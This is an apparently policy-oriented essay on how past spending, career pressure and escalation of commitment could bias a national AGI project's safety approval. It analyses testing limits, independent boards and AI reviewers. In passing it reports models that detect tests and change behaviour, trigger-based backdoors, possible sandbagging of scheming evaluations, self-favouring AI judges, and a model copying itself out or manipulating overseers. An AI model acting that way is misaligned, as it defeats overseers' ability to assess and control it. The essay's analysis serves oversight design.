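Most of the money in an AGI project would go into things that outlast any one model. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If everything in it wore out after five years, the total would be about $42.5 billion, so a training run that filled the whole centre for three months would use up about $2.1 billion. If the government then refused to use the model, that money would be gone, but the centre would have 95% of its working life left for other models.

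Failed experiments, trial runs and larger training runs would all add to the sunk costs. Chessen and Martell thought in 2025 that training one model might cost $100 billion by 2027. That now looks high, because Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The data centre, staff and research results carry over to the next model, but public promises don't. The embarrassment of breaking a promise is still to come, though, and falls mostly on the leader who made it.

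So a refusal would waste much less than the one at Shoreham, where the finished plant had no salvage value. Officials might see it differently, because opponents would probably quote the full $38 billion even though 95% of the centre is still useful. A leader who expects to hear that figure repeatedly has a reason to avoid refusing.

How much of the investment can be reused also depends on what has gone wrong. If tests reveal a fault peculiar to one model, the project can train another in the same data centre. If they suggest that the project's whole method produces models nobody can control, there may be no other model to train, and most of the investment is at risk after all. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a project's leaders should keep open the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that they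 can't do it safely. Giving up becomes more expensive with each data centre the project builds.

Past investment might therefore bias leaders' judgment of whether a model's fault can be fixed more than their judgment of whether the model is safe. They could withhold the model, announce the fault and start fixing it, which would look cautious to outsiders even if the leaders were too confident that the fault could be fixed.

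### How quickly the model would lose value

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

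These figures are the costs of running models on benchmarks, and they don't measure what a model is worth to a government. They do suggest how soon others can do cheaply what only the newest model could do at first.

This could reduce the pressure to call a flagship model safe. Leaders give up little by withholding a model that will be ordinary in a year, and they can promise a better one soon. It could also increase the pressure, because every month of testing uses up part of the model's short useful life. A simple example shows when each effect applies. Suppose using the model is worth 100 in its first three months, and its value then falls at one of Epoch's two rates.

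| Fall in value per quarter | Value over the model's whole life | Lost by never using it | Lost by waiting one quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 152 | 152 | 100 (66% of the total) |
| 32% | 313 | 313 | 100 (32% of the total) |

A faster fall reduces the loss from refusing permanently. Waiting three months loses 100 in both rows, so under the forward-looking rule a faster fall is never a reason to accept more risk. But a leader who wants something to show for the money spent on training may look at the percentages instead, and losing two-thirds of everything the model could ever deliver sounds much worse than losing a third. The first reading is therefore right about permanent refusals, while the second describes a likely temptation when deciding whether to test for another three months, which is probably the decision projects face more often.

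Roodman and Bye suggest that costs may fall so steeply at first because companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If a national project had no competitors at home, its model might keep its value for longer.

### Why tests would not settle the question

Suppose the benefit of using an AGI model now, B, is 1 and the loss from a disaster, L, is 1,000. The limit on acceptable risk, B/L, is then 0.1%. Many people would put L far higher for a system that could cause a global catastrophe, which would lower the limit further.

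Suppose officials initially think the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a dangerous model would do something harmful in a fixed share of test runs. The table shows how many harmless runs in a row they would need to see before their estimated probability of danger fell below 0.1%.

| Harmful runs, if the model is dangerous | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 6,900 |
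| 1 in 10,000 | About 69,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyzes the same kind of problem for a smaller loss, one 100 times as large as the loss from a delay. It concludes that existing practice can comfortably supply enough tests if a dangerous model would fail one time in 100, but not if it would fail one time in 10,000.

All of these figures assume that a dangerous model misbehaves as often in tests as it would in use, which may be false. A model can learn to recognise when it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and researchers have trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appears.

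If some dangerous models would behave well in every test, more testing can't reduce the risk below a certain level. If an official assumes that 5% of dangerous models would do this, even an unlimited number of clean runs leaves a 4.8% probability that the model is dangerous, which is 48 times the limit. An official who saw the same results but assumed 0.05% would be left with a probability of 0.05% and could approve the model. The tests don't provide either figure, so each official has to argue for one.

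This problem affected Google DeepMind's attempt to show that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness (roughly, what a model understands about itself and its circumstances) all essentially checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers also objected that a model with even modest awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on the tests, so the safety case assumed what it set out to show. They did not argue that the model would cause severe harm.

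One way around the problem is to make the safety case depend less on what the model can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case that relies on physical safeguards and on checking the code the model writes, both of which should work however capable the model is. But that case assumes people in the workspace follow the rules, and it leaves out deliberate misuse. The same argument would be much harder to make for a model that millions of strangers can use.

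Other industries have numerical limits that an official can't easily adjust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours in aviation. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do, or ask how much risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. A project that can choose its own baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous with the same test results.

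Britain's principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" also leaves room for judgment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends it for AI because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would otherwise seem infinitely bad. In the threshold rule, an infinite L gives a limit of zero, so no official could ever approve anything. Under the British principle, somebody still has to decide whether another three months of testing is reasonable, and a leader who hates delay will require less testing.

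#### How much bias it would take

Past spending raised estimates of success in the radar-plane story from 34% to 41%, but it isn't clear how an equally strong bias would affect estimates of a very small risk. A fall of seven percentage points would turn a 7% chance of disaster into zero. Measured in odds, however, the same shift is a factor of about 1.35, and dividing the odds of disaster by that factor would change the decision only if an unbiased assessor put the risk between 0.1% and 0.135%. The radar-plane experiment therefore doesn't show whether distorted beliefs would be decisive or almost irrelevant.

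Private motives are more clearly dangerous here. An official who would personally lose 20 by refusing, as in the earlier example, would now accept a risk of 2.1% instead of 0.1%. When the public gains little from haste, a modest personal stake can outweigh the public's interest in waiting, even for an official who counts the full loss from a disaster.

### Having no commercial competitor

AI companies compete for customers, which gives each of them a reason to release a model before its testing is complete. A single national project could spend another three months testing without losing customers. If it pooled the West's computing power, it might also build a longer lead over China and have more time to spare later.

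Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but probably not by much. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and regulation could slow down competing companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals.

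A national project would lose that scrutiny. Forethought points out that fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. It would also have no other developers' results to compare with its own. When several developers run the same test and some of their models fail, everyone learns that the test can detect problems. A lone project whose model passes can't tell as easily whether the model is safe or the test is weak.

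A national project with no competitor also lacks the fallback that NASA had when it brought Starliner back empty. Suppose the flagship model is worth 10 to the country over the next three months. If another developer already has an approved model worth 9, using the flagship now adds only 1, and with L at 1,000 the limit is 0.1%. If there is no other model, using the flagship adds 10, and the limit is 1%. An unbiased official would therefore accept ten times the risk when there is no alternative, and investigators comparing a national project with a private company could mistake this for bias.

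However, the project could fall back on its previous approved model, which it would presumably still have. If that model provided most of the benefit, the limit would stay near 0.1%. This gives leaders a reason to keep the old model running, and everyone a reason to be suspicious of claims that the new one is so much better that the country can't wait.

The government may also find the extra time hard to use. Forethought argues that a government that centralised development to beat China may find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. More time reduces bias only if leaders spend it on tests that could show the model is unsafe, whereas outside critics can embarrass leaders who would rather not know. Losing those critics therefore seems to increase the bias in the safety declaration more than ending the race for customers reduces it.

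The published arguments about centralising cover much more than this decision. Forethought expects a single project's model would be harder to steal, though thieves would have more reason to try. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls the overall question very unclear. Chessen and Martell also object to concentrating power. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise.

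Making the project public would make its safety declaration more reliable in some ways and less in others. Outsiders could question the tests, but the project might also have a president's name and perhaps a launch date attached to it, which would make the model harder to withhold. A secret project would break fewer promises by withholding its model, but fewer people would notice if it released the model anyway.

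### Escalation in AI systems that act as reviewers

A national project would produce more test results than its staff could read, so AI systems would probably review some of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that developers already use language models as judges because human evaluation has become too expensive. AI reviewers don't face elections, but they may have learned escalation of commitment from the human writing they were trained on.

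Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They first had it split $20 million between two divisions, as in Staw's experiment. When the first investment had gone badly, o4-mini gave that division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the original choice itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in both cases. Being responsible for the original choice therefore slightly reduced what it gave a failing division, the opposite of Staw's finding. As an adviser, it endorsed none of the 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

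Other arrangements produced far more escalation.

| Arrangement | Trials | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, having chosen the failing division | 500 | 23% of the new money went to it |
| Two agents, one of them in charge | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two agents as equals | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| Alone, playing an executive under personal pressure | 2,000 | 68.95% of the money went to the failing division |

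The result for agents deliberating as equals is alarming if it holds up, because a project might well ask several copies of a model to agree on a verdict. But there are reasons to doubt it. The reported share of money going to one division averages 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, yet 0.487 overall, when the average of the two groups should be about 0.73. The group averages also match the escalation rates digit for digit, which suggests a copying error. And no agent deliberated alone for three rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of deliberating for longer.

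In the last row, the prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed the division for over two decades, whose stock options depended on it, and who was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Such an executive would gain personally by funding the division, so o4-mini may simply have played a selfish character well, which fits the career view better than a sunk cost effect. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, only an even split of the money as a benchmark.

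Several newer models have replaced o4-mini, so its exact rates are a poor guide to the reviewers a project would use now. But the study shows that the same model can look nearly immune to escalation in one arrangement and highly prone to it in another. A project that tested its AI reviewer alone, with a neutral prompt, would not know how it behaved as one of several reviewers, or after reading that the nation's future depended on the flagship model.

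#### Newer models

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested more recent models with a task closer to real work. Each model had to find an answer by searching a set of invented documents. Some runs started with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. The dead-end record made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The switch rate fell from 100% to 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and from 100% to 95% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next had the largest drop, at 63.5 percentage points.

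Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. As in the recent experiments with people, past effort mattered more reliably than responsibility for it. But this isn't clean evidence of a sunk cost effect, because a model might treat ten searches along one path as a sign that the path is worth following, or just continue the pattern in the prompt.

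Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave business stories about sunk costs to gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. It showed no sunk cost effect in any version, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. Bose also found that a model's behaviour can change when the prompt names the experiment. In a famous conformity test, the same model never went along with a wrong majority until the prompt named the test, and then it did so 83.3% of the time. This casts some doubt on the reassuring half of Barkett and colleagues' results. They kept Staw's company, divisions and even his dates, so o4-mini may have recognised the textbook case and given the textbook answer.

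GPT-5 stuck with goals longer than people did in a task designed to study this kind of persistence, according to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). Telling an AI reviewer to be objective may not help. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave three older models instructions meant to counter biased judgment, and the models' accuracy fell by 4.4% on a set of problems that included sunk costs.

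An AI reviewer might also favour a model because the two are similar. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. *CAREBench* (2026), however, found no strong pattern of this kind when leading models graded answers about child safety. *EvalSafetyGap* describes safety review by a model from the same family as a conflict of interest. A private developer can use a competitor's model instead, but a national project with no competitor might have only models related to its flagship.

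### Internal use, limited use and wide release

A government could declare a model safe for the project's own staff to use, for example to speed up research. It could also declare it safe for chosen agencies or companies, or for release to the public. Approval at one level of access doesn't justify approval at the next, because a model that is safe under restricted access may pose other risks once it has new users or more powerful tools, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns.

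Political pressure would probably be greatest at wide release, because a president would have promised it and a refusal would be most visible then. Misuse by strangers also becomes a serious danger at that stage. But outsiders would know that a decision was coming, and the project would already have some experience of the model in use.

Pressure from past spending would be greatest when officials decide whether to allow internal use, well before wide release. Suppose internal use provides 40% of a model's value, limited use another 30% and wide release the last 30%. An official who refuses wide release gives up 30% and still gets some return on the training run, while one who refuses internal use gives up everything. The people deciding on internal use would also have built the model and want to work with it, and they might not think of the decision as a safety declaration.

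Internal use is dangerous too. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several ways a catastrophe could begin before any release. Someone could steal the model or misuse it from inside the project. The model could also copy itself out of the government's computers, manipulate its overseers, or speed up research until people could no longer monitor it. For these dangers, L is about as large for internal use as for wide release, and far fewer people are in a position to object.

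A bias would therefore matter most in the first decision to use the model internally if the main danger is losing control of it, though the decision to release it widely would matter more if the main danger is misuse by outsiders. The first decision would also affect later ones, because once researchers rely on the model every day, withdrawing it would stop their work. The project could then have good forward-looking reasons to keep a model it should never have approved.

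## Whether separating the judge from the project reduces the bias

One remedy for a biased safety declaration is to give the decision to someone who didn't build the model. As with other remedies, whether this works depends on what causes the bias. A new judge has no earlier choice to defend, which helps if the cause is self-justification. But a new judge who answers to the same president may face the same career pressure as the old one.

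| Remedy | Cause it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Change the decision-maker | The need to defend one's own earlier choice |
| Fix a limit before the results arrive | Hopeful readings of bad results |
| Judge officials on how they decide, whatever the outcome | Fear of blame for a bad outcome |
| Reduce the personal cost of stopping | Careers that depend on the project |
| Let outsiders see the evidence | Private knowledge that the project is failing |

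A project worth finishing needs none of these, and a newcomer eager to look independent could do harm by stopping it.

### Changing the decision-maker

Bank records allow a test outside the laboratory because they show whether a loan officer kept supporting a borrower in trouble. In 2002 Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley published an analysis of more than 900 lending decisions at one bank, which tried to limit escalation by changing the officer in charge and by monitoring risky borrowers more closely. Both measures reduced escalation, but the threat of closer monitoring also made officers reluctant to put borrowers in the risk categories that would trigger it. As a result, some of the loans that most needed closer monitoring could go without it.

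Nobody assigned borrowers to officers at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, though real money and careers were at stake. American rules for some banks now require "independent, ongoing credit review" that reports to the board, according to Community Banking Connections' *The Importance of Loan Risk Rating Systems*. If the review is continuous, an officer gains less by holding back a bad rating.

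In 1987 Staw and Ross advised companies to replace managers mid-project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. They also suggested telling competent managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so stopping would feel less dangerous. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested both ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm.

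The employees imagined running one of the firm's divisions, which had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending, and half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision showed good judgement, and others that it could be viewed as a disaster and showed poor judgement. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of earning back the whole $100,000. That chance was worth $20,000 on average, so they should have stopped. The table shows how many continued.

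| Who authorised the spending | Mild feedback | Harsh feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Changing the decision-maker made little difference overall. Of those who had authorised the spending, 50% continued (30 of 60), compared with 45% of those who took over (26 of 58). Reassurance backfired, since people who were told their judgement had been good were the most likely to continue.

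The answers to a second question give a better reason to bring in a newcomer. Barton and colleagues asked each person for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. Under the forward-looking rule the answer is 40%, because 40% of $100,000 is $40,000. People who had authorised the spending required an average of 29% after mild feedback and 49% after harsh feedback, while those who took over required 41% and 40%. The newcomers' averages were close to the right answer and barely changed with the feedback, although individual answers varied widely.

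Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep its original managers and be blunt about bad results. That advice would be risky for a safety decision. Everyone in the experiment already knew the bad results, but engineers who expect harsh treatment may not report them. Participants could also have taken the mild feedback as information about the sale, because praise for the original judgement suggests that the sale was still a good bet.

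Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, had students circle every letter "a" in a text under a time limit. Some set their own target, some were given one, and others took over a target that a predecessor had set and missed. When offered two more minutes, those who had set the target planned to spend 71% of the time on it, compared with 51% for those who had inherited it. In a second experiment, willingness to continue averaged 85 out of 100 among those who had set the target and 66 among those who had inherited it, and how responsible people felt did not explain the gap. But letters already found still counted towards the old target, so continuing was often sensible. The experiments show that newcomers are more willing to switch, but not whether they make better decisions.

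#### When a successor still escalates

A successor who likes the project may escalate as much as its founder. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found in two experiments that people who had not made the first choice, but agreed with it, reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once preferences were taken into account, responsibility for the first choice had no further effect. If that is right, a president who replaces the head of an AGI project with another enthusiast will do little to reduce the bias.

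*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports contrary evidence. In its experiments, people were more likely to keep investing after their own choice than after one a computer had assigned, even after accounting for their preferences and even when they knew the computer had chosen well. Their decisions also had a lower expected value. The responsibility effect may therefore be real in some tasks, in which case handing the decision to someone else would help even if both people had the same opinions.

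Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested this remedy in two experiments that replicated and extended Staw's. The first found no evidence that the effect was stable over time, and FORRT's catalogue classes the replication as mixed. This evidence does not justify assuming that one handover would protect a project permanently. A new head who approves the next stage also then has their own decision to defend.

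Successors may also identify with the person they replace. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) told students that someone else had put money into a division that then did badly. Students asked to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings gave the division more new money than students asked to stay objective. A second experiment, about a manager who had hired a poor employee, had a similar result. In a third, economics students gave more to a predecessor's failing division after writing about working with other people than after writing about working alone.

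These experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, and two of the three results were barely significant, so the effect is probably smaller than they measured. The idea still matters for government, where a successor usually comes from the same party or department. Gunia and colleagues cite Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, his fellow Democrat and running mate, and raised the number to 537,000.

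How a project is first described may matter as much as who takes it over. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented projects from the start as a series of later options, such as expanding or stopping. People who had assessed a project this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less than newcomers did. This supports building planned decision points into an AGI project more than it supports changing who decides at them.

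### Whether reviewers report what they find

A reviewer can recognise a problem without reporting it. Loh, Coyte and Cheng (2019), in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, asked accounting students to play consultants reviewing a late, unprofitable computer-chip project whose manager wanted to continue. Some played employees from elsewhere in the company and others outside consultants. Top management asked half of each group only to check that the manager had followed procedures, and the other half to report any concerns as well.

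Asking for concerns made the internal reviewers less willing to raise them. Their willingness to arrange a meeting with top management fell from 6.39 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, and they agreed more with the manager's decision. Outside consultants did not change significantly on either measure. Loh and colleagues think the request reminded internal reviewers that their report could hurt colleagues. However, a score of 5.00 still leans toward speaking up, and the analysis left out 56 of the 160 students, mostly because they had misread their role or task.

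Loh and colleagues also cite evidence that separating the first investment decision from later funding decisions can make people understate the initial cost more. Something similar could happen in an AGI project if the people who start a training run know that a different body will have to deal with an unsafe result.

### Limits, accountability and penalties

In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing commitment to a failing investment. Commitment fell when people set a minimum result in advance and agreed to change course if they missed it. It also fell when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome, and when failure threatened them less.

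In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the finding about accountability, copying the materials and procedure as closely as they could, and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. The catalogue entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed. The failure greatly weakens the case for expecting officials to become less biased just because someone will inspect their reasoning, though inspection may still catch errors.

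Some indirect evidence supports setting limits in advance. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (2017) found that people who plan to stop and think are more likely to do so, and then make better use of new information. But such a plan is weaker than a limit, since people can think again and still continue.

Repeated reviews by the same people seem to reduce the bias slowly. Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, gave 110 students a series of decisions about a radar plane that kept needing more money. The estimated share who continued fell from 98% at the first chance to abandon the project to 68% at the fourth, so a safety board that behaved this way would be a poor safeguard even after four meetings. The students also became angrier and less confident.

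Simonson and Staw found that making failure less threatening reduced commitment, while Barton and colleagues found that reassurance increased it. These results on lower penalties conflict, but reassuring a manager is different from removing a penalty. Shoreham's owner gave up the plant once a settlement restored its finances, without needing praise for the decision to build it.

It also matters which penalty is reduced. The official in the earlier example lost 10 by withholding a model, gained 5 if its release went well and lost 200 if it ended in disaster, while the public's limit was 1%.

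| Change to the official's incentives | Highest risk the official would accept |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.3% |
| No penalty for withholding | 2.4% |
| Half the penalty for a disaster | 14.3% |

Officials become more careful when they are forgiven for withholding a release, but less careful when they are forgiven for accidents. Even with no penalty for withholding, they accept more risk than the public should, because a successful release still brings them a reward.

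### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these remedies in a 2025 proposal for a centralised American AGI project. Each model would have to pass checkpoints before pre-training (the main training run), after pre-training, before internal use, and before it gets access to further systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case to a board, and the model could proceed only if a supermajority agreed. Congress would give the board legal authority, so its decisions would bind the project.

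A board of civilian technical experts would set the acceptable levels of risk. Inside the project, an audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for gaps in those rules, and a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. The monitors would have no say in whether to train or use a model.

Reports on dangerous capabilities would be due at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The bank study suggests that the first two triggers are useful because they don't depend on how staff describe a model. Staff can avoid a trigger that does, much as loan officers avoided bad ratings.

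Under this design the project stops unless the board votes to continue. The gambling experiment that Gely described suggests that this default should reduce inertia. The design also makes stopping easier than continuing in other ways. The President or any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to training, although longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

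### One model at a checkpoint

Suppose a model has finished training and its developers want to use it to speed up their own research. The board decided before training began that the probability of disaster has to be below 0.1%.

Commitment could affect the outcome from the first step, when the technical teams write the safety case. They choose the tests and the assumptions, including what share of dangerous models would behave well throughout testing. If they assume 0.05%, as in the earlier example, they can report a risk of half the limit after enough clean tests.

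The risk monitoring team then makes its own estimate. If it assumes 5%, it gets a risk of 4.8% from the same results. Neither team has made an arithmetic mistake or hidden a result. Without a separate team, the board might have seen only the lower number.

The monitors work for the project and may depend on the developers for data and explanations. They might soften their estimate for the same reason that Loh's internal reviewers hesitated. The board could reduce this risk by asking for the monitors' figure before reading the developers' case. The auditors check whether the teams ran the tests they promised, but that won't settle whether the assumption should be 0.05% or 5%.

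The board now has to decide which assumption to believe, so it matters who appointed it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no exact figure for the supermajority. The table assumes five members who judge independently, each with a 50% chance of approving a dangerous model and an 80% chance of approving a safe one.

| True state of the model | Approved if three of five must agree | Approved if four of five must agree |
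| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 50% | 19% |
| Safe | 94% | 74% |

The higher bar blocks many more of the dangerous models but also rejects about a quarter of the safe ones. It makes no difference if all five members follow the same political signal, because they then vote as one.

If the board refuses, the developers can revise the case and return. If a dangerous model had a 19% chance of approval each time and the members judged each attempt afresh, it would have a 46% chance of being approved at least once in three attempts. Requiring new evidence in each resubmission would help, provided that someone other than the developers decides what counts as new.

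In this design the board both sets and applies the limit, so members under pressure could also raise it to 5% and approve the model without disputing the monitors' estimate. If they approve the model, they will already have called it safe when they consider the next request, for wider access.

### Reviewers with the same sponsor

A president who has promised the country a model could fill the board with people who are also committed to delivering it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

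These rules make it harder to appoint loyalists, but they depend on the Senate being less committed to the project than the President is. If both parties have supported the project, a board with members from both could still have the same sponsors as the project. The preference experiments are a reason to ask candidates, before they are appointed, what they thought of the project as well as whether they worked on it. Ajax shows the risk of a minister relying on insiders for the final assurance.

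Binding authority also helps, because officials can reject advice. The nuclear safety board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but need not accept. In the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. Congress had binding power over the American supersonic airliner and the Super Collider, and used it to cancel both.

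### Limits that the project can rewrite

A limit set in advance holds only if the rules make it hard to change. Work on the Super Collider, for example, continued after the estimate passed the official limit. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the AI company Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project would have no domestic competitor to use as an excuse for relaxing its limit, but it could use a foreign one.

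The limit should be open to change, because the right limit rises when using the model now becomes more valuable, as it might if a hostile state made progress. But an official committed to the project would give that reason whether or not it justified a higher limit.

One answer is to apply any new limit only to models that have not begun training. Officials could then correct a bad limit without rescuing the model they are judging. This would be too slow in a real emergency, so Congress could keep the power to make an exception. The temptation to rescue the model would then pass to people who know less about it, but they would at least have to act openly or answer to colleagues outside the project.

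### Lost expertise and lost time

The people who know a model best are usually the ones who built it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a national project might have drafted many or most of the staff of the leading AI companies, which would leave few outsiders qualified to question them. She suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations and from people who test defence technology. General expertise in AI may not be enough, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

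A 1983 report by the US National Research Council addressed a similar problem in the regulation of hazardous chemicals. It recommended that agencies distinguish clearly between assessing a risk, which is a matter of evidence, and managing it, which also requires judgements about which risks are worth taking. But it did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because separating them might make communication worse. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a separate team for AGI because the stakes are higher and geopolitics could distort people's view of the risk. She proposes regular contact, such as weekly meetings, to keep the monitors informed.

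Weekly meetings could also create the kind of attachment that Gunia and colleagues found. A project could limit this by rotating the monitors, though each rotation would lose some knowledge. It could also have them work from the developers' raw data and keep their estimates private until the vote. It probably has to accept some attachment, because monitors who don't understand the model would be easier to mislead than monitors who like its developers.

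Separation can also delay a safe system. If the public would lose 1 unit of value from another three months of review and 1,000 units from a disaster, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A review that lowers an honest estimate of that probability from 4.8% to 4.75% is not worthwhile, even though the model remains far too dangerous to use. The board should then refuse the model and stop funding that kind of review, and the developers should look for another way to show it is safe.

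Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that long pauses are likely. She thinks a project may be able to train very advanced models before complete safety cases for them are possible, and that it should wait if so. Such a pause would strain her design most, because leaders have the strongest reason to change the standard when they can't meet it and can't say when they will.
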